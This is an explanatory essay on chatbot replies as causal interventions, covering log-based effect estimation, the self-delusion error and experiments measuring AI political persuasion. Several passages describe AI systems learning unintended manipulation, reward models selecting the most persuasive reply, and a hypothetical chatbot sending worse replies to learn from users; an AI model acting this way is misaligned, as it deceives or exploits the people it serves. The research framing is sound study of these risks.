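# Chatbot replies as uncontrolled interventions on users' beliefs and behaviour

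## Observing people, acting on them and experimenting on them

Chatbots are programs that converse with people in writing. The best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which are statistical systems that developers fit to enormous collections of text. People ask them for recipes and computer code, and also for advice on their health, their marriages and how to vote. Such advice can change what a person believes or does next. The person's reaction, perhaps a thumbs-down or a follow-up question, is evidence of the advice's effect. Companies store some of this evidence and train later versions of the model on it.

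One can argue from these facts that a chatbot which learns from its users is already experimenting on them, without the controls that a university or hospital would require. This claim can be taken literally as well as metaphorically, because statisticians and philosophers have given fairly exact meanings to observing, intervening and experimenting. The argument depends on which of these a chatbot does.

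### One turn of a conversation

The program starts with the conversation so far and usually some company instructions that the user never sees. The language model uses this text to assign a probability to each word that might come next. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of "Mary had a little", after which "lamb" is by far the most likely word. The software picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The choice of word usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

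Together, these word-by-word probabilities give every possible reply a probability, and the user receives one draw. Two political scientists, Fresh and Shin (2026), write this compactly in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*. The conversation so far is the history, H, and the next message is A. A policy, π, is the rule that turns the history into probabilities over possible messages, and A ~ π(· | H) means that the program draws its message from those probabilities. The policy includes the hidden instructions, the way the developers trained the model, and the setting that makes the draw more or less random.

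The user reads the message and writes back, the new message joins the history, and the policy applies again. The user therefore also steers the conversation, and the same policy will produce quite different conversations with a hostile user and a curious one. Users' own messages may also influence them. Fresh and Shin point to older psychological research in which people brought their attitudes into line with what they had said or done.

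After a conversation ends, the chatbot's company may keep it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations, unless they opt out.

### Seeing and doing

A low barometer reading is good evidence of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. Low air pressure causes both the reading and the storm, and when someone moves the needle by hand, the reading no longer depends on the pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this example to distinguish the probability of a storm given that someone has seen the needle at "low" from the probability given that someone has put it there.

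Ordinary probability notation has no way to write the question about putting the needle there. The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied one, the do-operator. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, defines

P(Y = y | do(X = x))

as the probability of the outcome y if someone imposed X = x on the whole population. Without the "do", the expression gives only how often y occurs among the cases where X happened to equal x. In a mathematical model of the situation, the operator deletes whatever process normally decides X, puts the fixed value in its place and leaves all the other processes alone. An intervention, then, is an action that sets something in the world, as opposed to merely recording it. What a chatbot sets is the text that a user reads.

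Language models can go badly wrong when they confuse observing an action with taking one. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind, illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert at work, but these records leave out where the prize was. It therefore learns that the opened box always holds the prize, which is correct as long as the expert does the opening. When the model has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own pick as it would treat the expert's, it will give the prize a probability of 1, whichever box it picked. The right probability is 1/2, because the model's choice, unlike the expert's, carries no information about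 the boxes.

Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion. Their other example is an imaginary fast-food chatbot that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The chatbot could then treat its own sentence as evidence that there are. Text the model produces is an intervention and text from outside it is an observation, so the model can learn about the menu only from the customer's reply, a protest that the menu has tacos instead.

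The same distinction applies to the data companies use to build chatbots. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists text that is public on the internet, data from third parties, and what users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. In an old forum thread, a stranger might advise someone to leave a job, and the person might write back with thanks. The advice was the stranger's intervention, not the model's, so for the model the thread is observational data, a record of what people did or wrote without the learner having acted on them. In a stored chat, by contrast, the person was reacting to words that the company's own policy produced.

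Collecting more observational data does not remove the need for causal assumptions. Pearl writes that every causal conclusion rests on at least one causal assumption that such data cannot test, and that a large sample makes many other kinds of prior assumption matter less, but not the causal ones. Across a million threads, people who are told "leave the job" might end up happier, but this might be because strangers give that advice mostly to people whose jobs are dreadful and who would have left anyway.

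### Treatment effects and confounding

What does it mean to say that a reply changed somebody? The usual answer in statistics compares two outcomes for the same person. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, lays out the version that he credits to the statistician Donald Rubin. For a person u, let Yt(u) be the outcome if u gets the treatment, and Yc(u) the outcome if u gets the alternative. These are potential outcomes, and the effect of the treatment on u is the difference:

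Yt(u) − Yc(u)

An effect is therefore always relative to an alternative. A chatbot's advice may leave a user worse off than a doctor's advice would, but better off than no advice.

Nobody can observe a person's outcome both with and without a treatment, since each person either gets it or does not. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Flicking a light switch on and off gets around the problem, on the reasonable assumption that the room stays the same in between. But a person who has read an argument cannot go back to not having read it. Researchers can instead estimate the average effect over many people, which is what "treatment effect" usually means.

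Even the average effect of a reply is easy to get wrong. Suppose a chatbot sends a consoling reply to users who sound unhappy and a brisk reply to everyone else, all of them later rate their mood from 0 to 100, and the consoling reply would leave any user 5 points happier than the brisk one. The unhappy users, who would have scored 40 after a brisk reply, score 45, and the others score 60. Comparing the groups gives 45 − 60 = −15, so a reply that would help any user looks harmful. In Holland's algebra, this gap is the sum of the true effect, +5, and the difference the groups would have shown if both had received the brisk reply, 40 − 60 = −20.

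The −20 is due to confounding, in which a hidden common cause, here unhappiness, influences both the reply and the later mood. Such a cause can make two things occur together when neither causes the other, as with the barometer and the storm, or it can outweigh a real effect, as it does here. According to Pearl, no statistical method can detect or correct confounding by itself; someone has to judge what causes what.

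Randomisation prevents this confounding, even when nobody knows what the confounders are. If a coin flip decides who gets which reply, both groups contain about the same share of unhappy users. When half the users in each group are unhappy, the consoled group averages 55 and the brisk group 50, which gives the true effect of 5 points. This is still only an average. A reply that cheers nine people by 10 points each and lowers the tenth by 40 also has an average effect of +5.

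Choosing an action is not a substitute for assigning it by coin toss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on causation, an experimenter freely chooses where to set a barometer needle, but looks at the air pressure first and sets the needle to match. The needle still predicts storms, even though a person now sets it. Philosophers therefore place further conditions on an ideal intervention. Whatever sets the variable must not affect the outcome by another route, as happens in a drug trial when the mere act of giving a pill makes patients feel better. It also must not depend on something that affects the outcome. A chatbot's reply sets what the user reads, so it is an intervention in the plain sense. But the reply depends on what the user has written, much as the needle's position depends on the air pressure, and whatever made the user write it may also affect the outcome. Some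 randomness remains in how the words are sampled once the conversation history is fixed, and how much that helps in estimating the reply's effects depends on what the logs record.

Studying whole conversations raises a further difficulty, even with random assignment, because participants help shape the conversations they have. Fresh and Shin imagine a study that randomly assigns people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot and then asks what they think of democratic institutions. In the uncivil group, a 40-year-old therapist soon calms the exchange down, while a 22-year-old internet troll answers with an insult and the exchange escalates. Their conversations differ because of who they are, which probably also shapes what they think of democracy. The study can therefore show the effect of assigning people one chatbot policy rather than another, but not the effect of an uncivil conversation without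 further assumptions.

### "Manipulation" and "uncontrolled"

"Manipulate" means different things when applied to variables and to people. Experimenters manipulate a variable, such as a dose or a temperature, by setting it and watching what follows. Rubin's 1975 dictum "no causation without manipulation", which the textbook chapter *Causality* adopts, uses the word in this harmless sense. According to the survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most philosophical accounts treat manipulating a person as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure such as nagging. For chatbots, it is enough to define manipulation more narrowly as influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. This definition excludes open nagging, which some philosophers would count.

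Every reply manipulates a variable, the text on the user's screen, but that does not mean every reply manipulates the user. Inferring the second from the first seems sound only if the two senses of "manipulate" are confused. A chatbot that correctly tells someone when the pharmacy closes has intervened, and may well change what that person does that evening, without deceiving them.

Manipulation in the bad sense can also occur without anyone intending it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, are concerned with systems that learn to manipulate people in training although no designer wanted it. They describe manipulation along four dimensions: whether training rewards the system for changing people, whether the system behaves as if it were planning to, whether people are unaware of the attempt, and whether it harms them. They also observe that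 people cannot consent to an influence they do not notice. Someone may, however, consent to being influenced without consenting to being studied, or the reverse.

An intervention can be "uncontrolled" in three ways. It may have no comparison group to show what would have happened otherwise. It may have no planned measurement, meaning that nobody decided beforehand which effects to look for, or when. Or the person may never have consented to being studied. A doctor who tries an unusual drug on a willing patient and charts the result has the measurement and the consent but no comparison group. A company that shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen users, a procedure known as an A/B test, has a comparison group and a planned measurement but often no specific consent. The researchers who tested AI-written comments on the Reddit forum r/changemyview also lacked their subjects' consent.

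An everyday chatbot reply is generally an uncontrolled intervention in the full sense, with no comparison group, follow-up or consent. Nobody gives a similar user a different answer for comparison or checks on either user a week later, and the user came to ask a question rather than volunteer for a study. These gaps need different remedies. Without a comparison group, people draw false conclusions, while a lack of consent wrongs the user even if the conclusions are sound. Randomising the replies would provide the comparison but make the question of consent more pressing.

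### Four claims in one

The statement that chatbots already experiment on their users combines several claims. A person could accept some and reject the rest, and different evidence is relevant to each.

1. Every reply is an intervention on the person who reads it. This requires only that the reply sets what the person reads. How large the effects are, and whether any of them amount to manipulation, are separate matters.

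2. Deployment yields data on the effects of these interventions. Users' reactions certainly come after the replies. The difficulty is whether the records can separate what a reply did from what the user would have felt or done anyway.

3. A system that learns from these data is an experimenter. An experimenter is an agent that chooses interventions in order to learn from their results, so this claim turns on purpose. A model might simply get better at pleasing people from records of replies that it chose for other reasons. There is also the possibility that the experimenter is the company and the model is its instrument.

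4. Such a system may choose replies for what they teach it. Doctors do this when they ask a question because the answer will tell two diagnoses apart. A chatbot that did the same might send a user a reply that was worse than the best it had, because the user's reaction to it would be more informative.

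## What conversation logs reveal about cause and effect

A company that wants to know how its chatbot affects people usually starts from a log of what each user wrote, what the program replied and perhaps whether the user came back. How much the company can learn from the log depends on which cause it wants to study, because a conversation contains several. Fresh and Shin separate them by adding two variables to the history H, the message A and the policy π. U stands for the user's traits, such as curiosity, hostility or political knowledge, many of which nobody records. Y is an outcome after the conversation, such as an attitude or a decision to vote. U affects what the user writes, which in turn affects the replies, and U also affects Y directly.

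### Five effects of a conversation

The effect of being assigned to one condition rather than another is the easiest to measure. Random assignment identifies this effect, meaning the data can determine it without assumptions about who the participants are, as long as one person's condition does not influence another's outcome. Trials of persuasive chatbots rely on this design.

If the conditions are two policies, the comparison gives the policy effect, E[Y(π) − Y(π′)], where E stands for an average over people. A company can use this to estimate what would happen if it deployed one system rather than another. But each policy has to stay the same throughout the study. Fresh and Shin imagine a chatbot that learns from early participants which arguments work on people who distrust elections, then uses those arguments on later participants. Early and later participants have then met different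 policies, so the study has no single effect to measure. Even stable policies may differ in several ways at once. A chatbot told to be civil may also sound more expert and keep people talking for longer, and the policy effect does not show which of these mattered.

A message effect is more specific. It compares what would happen if, after the same history, the program sent message a rather than message a′:

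E[Y(H, a) − Y(H, a′)]

Identifying a message's effect from conversation logs requires that the choice of message be as good as random given the conversation history, and that each message have some chance of following that history. The same words must also amount to the same treatment, but a sympathetic sentence may sound sincere after a friendly exchange and sarcastic after a string of dismissive replies.

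The effect of a whole conversation is even harder to estimate. Fresh and Shin's therapist and internet troll had very different conversations with the same uncivil chatbot because of who they were. Comparing such conversations would show their effects only if people ended up in them at random, which is hardly possible when users write half of every conversation.

Researchers often care more about a feature of conversations, such as incivility, than about any particular transcript. Fresh and Shin suggest using random assignment to study such a feature. Assignment to the uncivil chatbot makes the troll's conversation much less civil but barely changes the therapist's, so researchers can use it to estimate the effect of incivility on people like the troll. This works only if assignment affects outcomes solely through incivility and never makes anyone's conversation more civil. Both conditions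 are doubtful, because an uncivil chatbot may also cut the conversation short, and some people respond to provocation by being friendlier.

### Why it helps that replies are partly random

Fresh and Shin are pessimistic about estimating the effects of messages in ordinary conversations, because the history a researcher sees may not capture every trait that shapes both the next message and the outcome. This is convincing for human speakers, because a canvasser on a doorstep responds to a face and a tone of voice that no transcript contains. A text chatbot, however, responds only to its input, which a company can store in full.

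A short derivation shows what follows. Write the reply as A = g(H, ε), where g is the program's fixed procedure and ε stands for the random numbers that the software draws when it picks words. The random numbers have nothing to do with who the user is. For a user with any traits u,

P(A = a | H = h, U = u) = P(g(h, ε) = a) = π(a | h)

and U has dropped out. The user's hidden traits helped to produce the history, but among users with exactly the same history, only luck decides who gets which reply. The software has in effect run a small lottery at every turn. The company also knows the odds. The propensity, π(a | h), is the product of the word-by-word probabilities that the model computed while writing.

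Known propensities allow a correction called inverse propensity weighting, which counts each user 1/π times. A reply with a one-in-five chance reaches about one in five of the users who could have received it, so each of them stands in for five. In symbols,

E[1{A = a} × Y / π(a | H)] = E[Y(a)]

where 1{A = a} equals 1 for users who received reply a and 0 for everyone else, and Y(a) is a user's outcome if the program sends a.

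The derivation needs several assumptions:

- The log holds everything that the program read, including hidden instructions, and the version and settings of the model.
- Every reply under comparison had a chance above zero in every history under study. A program that always picks the likeliest word fails this, since its propensities are all 0 or 1.
- One user's reply does not affect another user's outcome.
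- The company records the outcome for everyone.

In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, a study of how to compare language models, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) state the central assumption explicitly. Given the input and the model, the output must be independent of the user's hidden state. They call this assumption natural for "stateless" systems, whose output depends on the input and internal randomness rather than on who is asking, but warn that it generally fails over several rounds. By the fifth reply, a user's traits have influenced four earlier messages. Analysing each turn separately, with all the earlier messages included in H, deals with this problem if the log is complete.

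### A worked example

Suppose that 1,000 distressed and 1,000 calm users write to a chatbot. It sends a soothing reply to 80% of the distressed users and 20% of the calm ones, and a plain reply to the rest. In both groups, the soothing reply raises the share of users who return the next day by 10 percentage points.

| Users | Reply | Number | Returned | Propensity | Weight | Returned, after weighting |
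|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | Soothing | 800 | 480 (60%) | 0.8 | 1.25 | 600 |
| Distressed | Plain | 200 | 100 (50%) | 0.2 | 5 | 500 |
| Calm | Soothing | 200 | 80 (40%) | 0.2 | 5 | 400 |
| Calm | Plain | 800 | 240 (30%) | 0.8 | 1.25 | 300 |

Across all rows, 560 of the 1,000 users who got the soothing reply returned (56%), compared with 340 of the 1,000 who got the plain one (34%). This 22-point gap is more than twice the true effect, because distressed users got most of the soothing replies and are more likely to return whichever reply they get.

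After weighting, the users who received each kind of reply represent all 2,000 users. With the soothing reply, 600 + 400 = 1,000 of them return, or 50%, and with the plain reply, 500 + 300 = 800 return, or 40%. The difference of 10 points is the true effect. The propensities let the analyst recover it without finding out who was distressed.

### Exact texts and kinds of text

The example treats "soothing" as a single reply, but a real program can produce an enormous number of different texts. If each word of a 300-word reply had a 90% chance of appearing, the whole reply would have a chance of about one in 50 trillion. No other user would receive it, and the one who did would count as 50 trillion people. The histories are also a problem, because most conversations are unique after a few turns.

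The same multiplication undermines off-policy evaluation, which means judging a new version of a chatbot from an old version's logs. The weight on a logged reply is its probability under the new version divided by its probability under the old one. If the new version makes every word 1% more likely, a 500-word reply gets a weight of about 145. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, notes that the variance of such weights grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model of text, the chance that the old version writes something typical of the new one shrinks exponentially with length, even when the propensities are known perfectly. The paper concludes that evaluation from logs alone is impractical for open-ended writing.

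Sorting replies into a few kinds makes the weights manageable. The propensity of a kind is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts in it. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar sum in recommendation systems that pick items one after another when only the final set matters. The set's propensity is the sum of the probabilities of every order in which the system could have picked it. A company can't list every soothing reply, but it can estimate their total probability by running the same model on the same stored history 100 times. If 80 of the replies are soothing, the propensity is about 0.8.

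Replies may vary less in kind than the number of possible texts suggests. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how uncertain models are about each next word, in nats (a fair coin toss is about 0.69). When Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote its own chat replies, the median was 0.02 nats, against 1.74 when it read ordinary web text, so most of the words it wrote were nearly certain. The few open choices still allow a great many wordings, but these may all have the same tone. If all 100 reruns for a distressed user are soothing, the log contains no comparison between soothing and other replies for that user.

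The accuracy of estimates made from logs generally depends on how the original system spread its choices among the options. In an example from *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), data from a system that chose evenly among all its options often gave wildly wrong estimates of how another policy would perform. Data from a system that favoured the promising options gave better estimates, because the policy being evaluated favoured them too.

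In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) applied weighting by kind to a small set of real conversations. Seven students used a health-coaching chatbot and rated 280 of its replies. Ozolcer and Bae classified each reply by whether the chatbot had used a tool, such as web search, and by whether the reply was concise or detailed. They had to estimate the propensities afterwards with a statistical model, and they capped the weights at 50 so that no single reply could dominate.

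A policy of always using a tool scored 0.304 on Ozolcer and Bae's combined measure, against 0.044 for never using one, though the uncertainty intervals overlap. But users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities did worse with tools, both on the objective score and on satisfaction. The ranking also depends on how those two parts are combined, since never using a tool did slightly better on average on each part separately. The data come from only seven people, so these results don't settle whether tools help. Ozolcer and Bae limit the analysis to single turns and make no claim about effects over a long conversation. Over several turns, the probabilities multiply again. If the propensities in the worked example stayed the same for ten turns, a distressed user would have an 11% chance of ten soothing replies in a row, and a calm user would have a one in ten million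 chance.

### What a text bundles together

Suppose the weighting has worked and soothing replies do raise the return rate by 10 percentage points. The soothing replies may also have been longer or contained more questions or more agreement with the user, so we can't tell from this estimate whether sympathy itself brings people back. The estimate is still enough for a company that only wants to know whether to send more of these replies, since it would be sending them with all their other features.

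Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, set out when one feature of a text can be separated from the rest. Their main case is an earlier experiment in which 1,886 voters rated politicians' biographies on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Comparing biographies with and without a military background does not isolate its effect, because the biographies also differ in length and in what they mention about education and family. Assigning biographies to voters at random does not remove this confounding, because it lies in the texts rather than in the readers.

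Their key condition is separability, which means that the other features that influence readers must not fully determine the feature of interest or change because of it. In practice, one must be able to imagine the same biography with and without the military service. Separability ensures that texts with and without the feature both have some chance of occurring, whatever the other features are. An estimated propensity close to 0 or 1 suggests that the condition has failed. Military service probably meets it, but some of the most interesting features of chatbot replies look doubtful. For example, it is hard to imagine changing a reply from endorsing a user's plan to quit a job to challenging it without also changing the reasons it gives.

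Where separability holds, Imai and Nakamura use a language model to help with the adjustment. They have an open model write or reproduce the texts, extract its internal numerical representation of each one, and train a second network to condense that representation into a summary of whatever else in the text affects the ratings. Comparing texts with similar summaries then isolates the feature's effect. When they applied the method to the biographies, they found that military experience does affect voters' ratings on average. Unlike the derivation above, the method requires the model to choose words without randomness, because random wording could introduce confounding that the method does not track. The randomness comes from the prompts instead.

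Controlling for the entire text can make it impossible to estimate a feature's effect, as Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. A good enough numerical representation of a text reveals whether the feature is present, so no two texts with the same representation will differ on the feature, which leaves nothing to compare. A cruder representation leaves some confounding in place. Feldman and colleagues therefore remove information about the feature from the representation before controlling for the rest. This greatly reduced the error in their simulations, but the outcomes were synthetic, so the method has not yet been tested on human readers.

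Timing can also matter in a conversation. For example, a joke may work in the second reply but annoy the user in the tenth. According to *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026), Nakamura and Imai have extended their approach to sequences of features and their positions.

### What the log leaves out

Even for a well-defined kind of reply, the outcome may be missing. In Ozolcer and Bae's study, the students left a fifth of the replies unrated, so the analysis had to model who rates and who does not. Ordinary users can also leave the conversation. If a curt reply drives away the most upset users, the average mood of those who remain will rise even though the reply cheered nobody up. Weighting by the propensity of the reply does not correct this, because users leave after the reply has been randomly selected.

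Many of the outcomes that matter most happen outside the logged conversations. A log may show that someone asked about chest pain and never wrote again. That person may have seen a doctor, decided to ignore the pain, or switched to another chatbot. Companies therefore tend to rely on what they can count, such as return visits, which are also ambiguous. The soothing reply in the worked example may bring people back because it helped them or because it left their problem unsolved.

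Missing inputs are a different problem because they undermine the derivation itself. Some chatbots carry memories from one conversation to the next. If, in the worked example, only such a memory distinguished the distressed users from the calm ones and the log omitted it, all 2,000 users would look alike to the analyst. Half of them got the soothing reply, so everyone would seem to have had a propensity of 0.5. Every user would then count double, and the estimate would return to 22 points. Hidden instructions cause the same bias if the company tailors them to the user and does not store them, but they do no harm if they are the same for everyone. Outside researchers are worse off, because they seldom have the propensities at all. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) mentions not knowing the policy that produced the data as a common obstacle.

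Users may also choose the model. Jin and Syrgkanis give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries highly. The rating reflects the reader's taste as well as the model's quality. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that, under their assumptions, a randomised experiment combined with reruns of each model on stored inputs can identify how good the models are. Adding a large log of conversations in which users chose the model can make the estimates more precise, but a log of any size cannot replace the experiment.

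Fresh and Shin propose moving the randomisation inside the conversation. At a chosen turn, the software would draw the next message with probabilities that the researchers set using only the recorded history, so that no memory or instruction they had overlooked could influence the choice. Medical researchers already use a similar design, randomising the same patient at several stages of treatment. The results would hold only for the points in conversations where the software stepped in. Limiting the software to a short menu of messages would also provide repeated comparisons but make the exchange less like a normal conversation. With either change, the company would be experimenting deliberately instead of using randomness that was already there.

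### A model's own words are not evidence

Given the conversation history, a reply is independent of the user's hidden traits, so it gives the model that wrote it no new information about the user.

Suppose a model has learned from transcripts of human counsellors who knew their clients well and soothed 80% of the distressed ones and 20% of the calm ones. In these transcripts, a soothing reply is good evidence of distress. Now the model talks to someone who has a 50% chance of being distressed, and it happens to generate a soothing reply. The probability of distress should stay at 50%, because the user has revealed nothing. But if the model treats its own reply as it would a counsellor's, its estimate rises to 80%, and to 94% after a second soothing reply.

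This is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues illustrated with the prize and the frog. Their general solution is to drop one term. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the model observes afterwards. If someone who knows θ chose the action, the correct update is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "proportional to". If the model chose the action itself without knowing θ, the middle term has to go:

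P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The user's answer is still evidence, and the model should interpret it in light of its own previous reply. Someone who answers a soothing reply with "I'm fine, I only wanted the opening hours" has given evidence that they didn't need soothing.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated the error, using a slot machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the model imitated an expert who knew the best arm and pulled it 60% of the time. When the model treated its own pulls as evidence of which arm was best, it settled on the wrong arm in two of three 20-pull runs. It had pulled an arm early, inferred that an expert would have a reason to pull it, and pulled it again. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms at first and favoured the best one by the end of all three runs.

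Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible when the observations reveal a lot about the hidden fact, as when a user plainly describes being distressed. It is worst when users are vague and the model has no way to find out more. The standard way of running a language model does not prevent the error, because it adds the model's words and the user's to the history as the same kind of symbol. To correct this, Ortega and colleagues suggest letting the model act during training and then showing it what an informed expert would have done at that point. Recorded demonstrations alone are not enough, because they leave out what the expert knew.

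Newer models react differently to their own words than to other models' words. G. and Lindsey gave four chat models answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by the model itself and some by the others. Each model was more certain of the next word when reading its own answers. A version of Llama without the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant showed no such difference. Chat models therefore seem to contain some of the information they need to tell their actions from their observations. This result doesn't show whether they use that information to avoid self-delusion, since a model led into a false belief by its own words would also be very certain of its next word.

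The error can also persist after the conversation ends. Ortega and colleagues consider the extreme case in which a model's output dominates the text used to retrain it, and conclude that retraining would only confirm the model's biases. If chats from the counselling example were added to the training data without labels showing which words the model wrote, the next model would learn from the first model's guesses about distress as if they were the judgements of people who knew.

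## How much a persuasive conversation changes beliefs and actions

Logs of ordinary conversations are a poor guide to how much a chatbot can change people's beliefs and actions, so researchers have run controlled experiments in which they tell a chatbot to persuade people and then measure the effect.

### The standard trial

A participant first rates how much they agree with a statement, such as a policy proposal, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns them to a chatbot that argues for the statement or one that chats about a neutral topic, such as dogs or working from home. After the conversation, they rate their agreement again.

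The effect is the difference between the two groups' average second ratings, in percentage points. Suppose the average rises from 50 to 62 in the group that talked to the persuasive chatbot and from 50 to 53 in the neutral group. The effect is 9 points rather than 12, because people's answers drift for reasons unrelated to the arguments, and the neutral group's 3-point rise measures that drift. Researchers can make the estimate more precise by adjusting for the first rating, because someone who starts at 90 will probably finish near 90 whatever the chatbot writes.

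In Fresh and Shin's terms, the trial measures a policy effect, not the effect of any particular message.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) made this kind of trial well known. In the study, 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence each of them found convincing. Belief in the theories fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and none as false.

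### Which changes make a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three much larger experiments with UK adults for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). The participant count was 76,977, but this includes repeat participants, and the number of different people was 42,357. Each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions, for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. The persuasive conversations raised agreement by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

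Conversations persuaded people more than single messages did. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved readers by 6.9 points, and the conversation moved people 3.6 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages in the United States, but its studies were smaller.

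The *Science* experiments mainly compared ways of making a chatbot more persuasive. Developers first fit a model to an enormous body of text (pre-training), then adjust how it behaves (post-training), for instance to make it a helpful assistant. Whoever deploys the model can also give it instructions in a prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the pre-training, post-training and prompt, and whether the model received personal information about the participant.

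| Change | Added effect (pp) | Effect without the change (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pre-training (a prediction) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| A prompt to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
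| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the 3.5-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o to OpenAI's post-training, because the versions were thought to be the same size. That difference is larger than the 3.2 points they predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. They conclude that post-training and prompting will probably matter more than model size in the near future.

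Size still made a large difference across the whole range of models. Among the open models, which the researchers had post-trained identically, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points. The largest model had used about 5,000 times as much computing power as the smallest, which implies a gap of nearly 7 points. Commercial models showed no reliable relationship with size, but their developers had post-trained them in different, undisclosed ways, which could hide such a relationship.

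Personal information had a surprisingly small effect, given public worry about political messages tailored to individuals. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalization. All three used participants' initial opinions and their reasons for them, and two also used details such as age, education and party. None added more than 1 point to the persuasive effect. But every chatbot in the trials could read what the participant wrote and respond to it, so the comparison shows how little a profile adds to a conversation that the model can already tailor.

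### How a model learned to predict persuasion

The second model in the table is a reward model, a model that scores another model's outputs. To build it, Hackenburg and colleagues took 56,283 conversations from their first experiment and cut each one off after the first turn, the second turn and so on. They then trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict four things from each partial conversation: how far the participant's opinion would have moved by the end, whether the participant had given the latest message a thumbs-up, what the participant would write next, and how the participant would rate the conversation for qualities such as enjoyment and empathy. Only the predicted change of opinion mattered for the experiment. They added the other three tasks to stop the model from memorising quirks of the training data.

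In the later experiments, the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 possible replies at every turn. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. Since all the drafts followed the same conversation, having a participant who was easy to persuade should have raised every draft's score about equally. The choice of draft therefore depended mainly on the replies rather than on how easy the participant was to persuade.

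This procedure made Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It helped commercial models less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves less to choose between. This fits G. and Lindsey's finding that a chat model gives most of the words it writes a probability close to 1.

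The researchers also trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 conversations that had moved people further than predicted from their initial views and backgrounds. The gain was 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. This may be because an unusually large shift in a single conversation often depends more on the person than on what the chatbot wrote, so copying the chatbot's words reproduces little of it.

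### Facts, true and false

Hackenburg and colleagues gave their chatbots one of eight prompts. The most effective prompt told the model to supply facts and evidence. Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible worked better than some techniques that political scientists have studied in human persuaders, such as asking people about their views at length before arguing.

The researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

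The correlation between claims and persuasion is limited evidence that making more claims persuades people. The researchers assigned the prompts at random but not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for facts can also change a reply's length, tone and confidence. With only eight prompts, the correlation was also imprecise, estimated at 0.77 with an uncertainty interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

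Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested the same factual prompt on newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade. They measured the share of Americans who supported a policy after the conversation. GPT-5 moved this share by 20 points with the plain instruction but by only 11 with the factual prompt. GPT-4.1 also did worse with the factual prompt, while Claude and Grok did slightly better, though their differences could be due to chance.

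Chen and colleagues then had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with changes of opinion. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to phone a state representative, had the strongest association. GPT-5 often made them when it had the plain prompt. But a chatbot may suggest a phone call because the user has already been persuaded, in which case the suggestion would not have caused the change of opinion.

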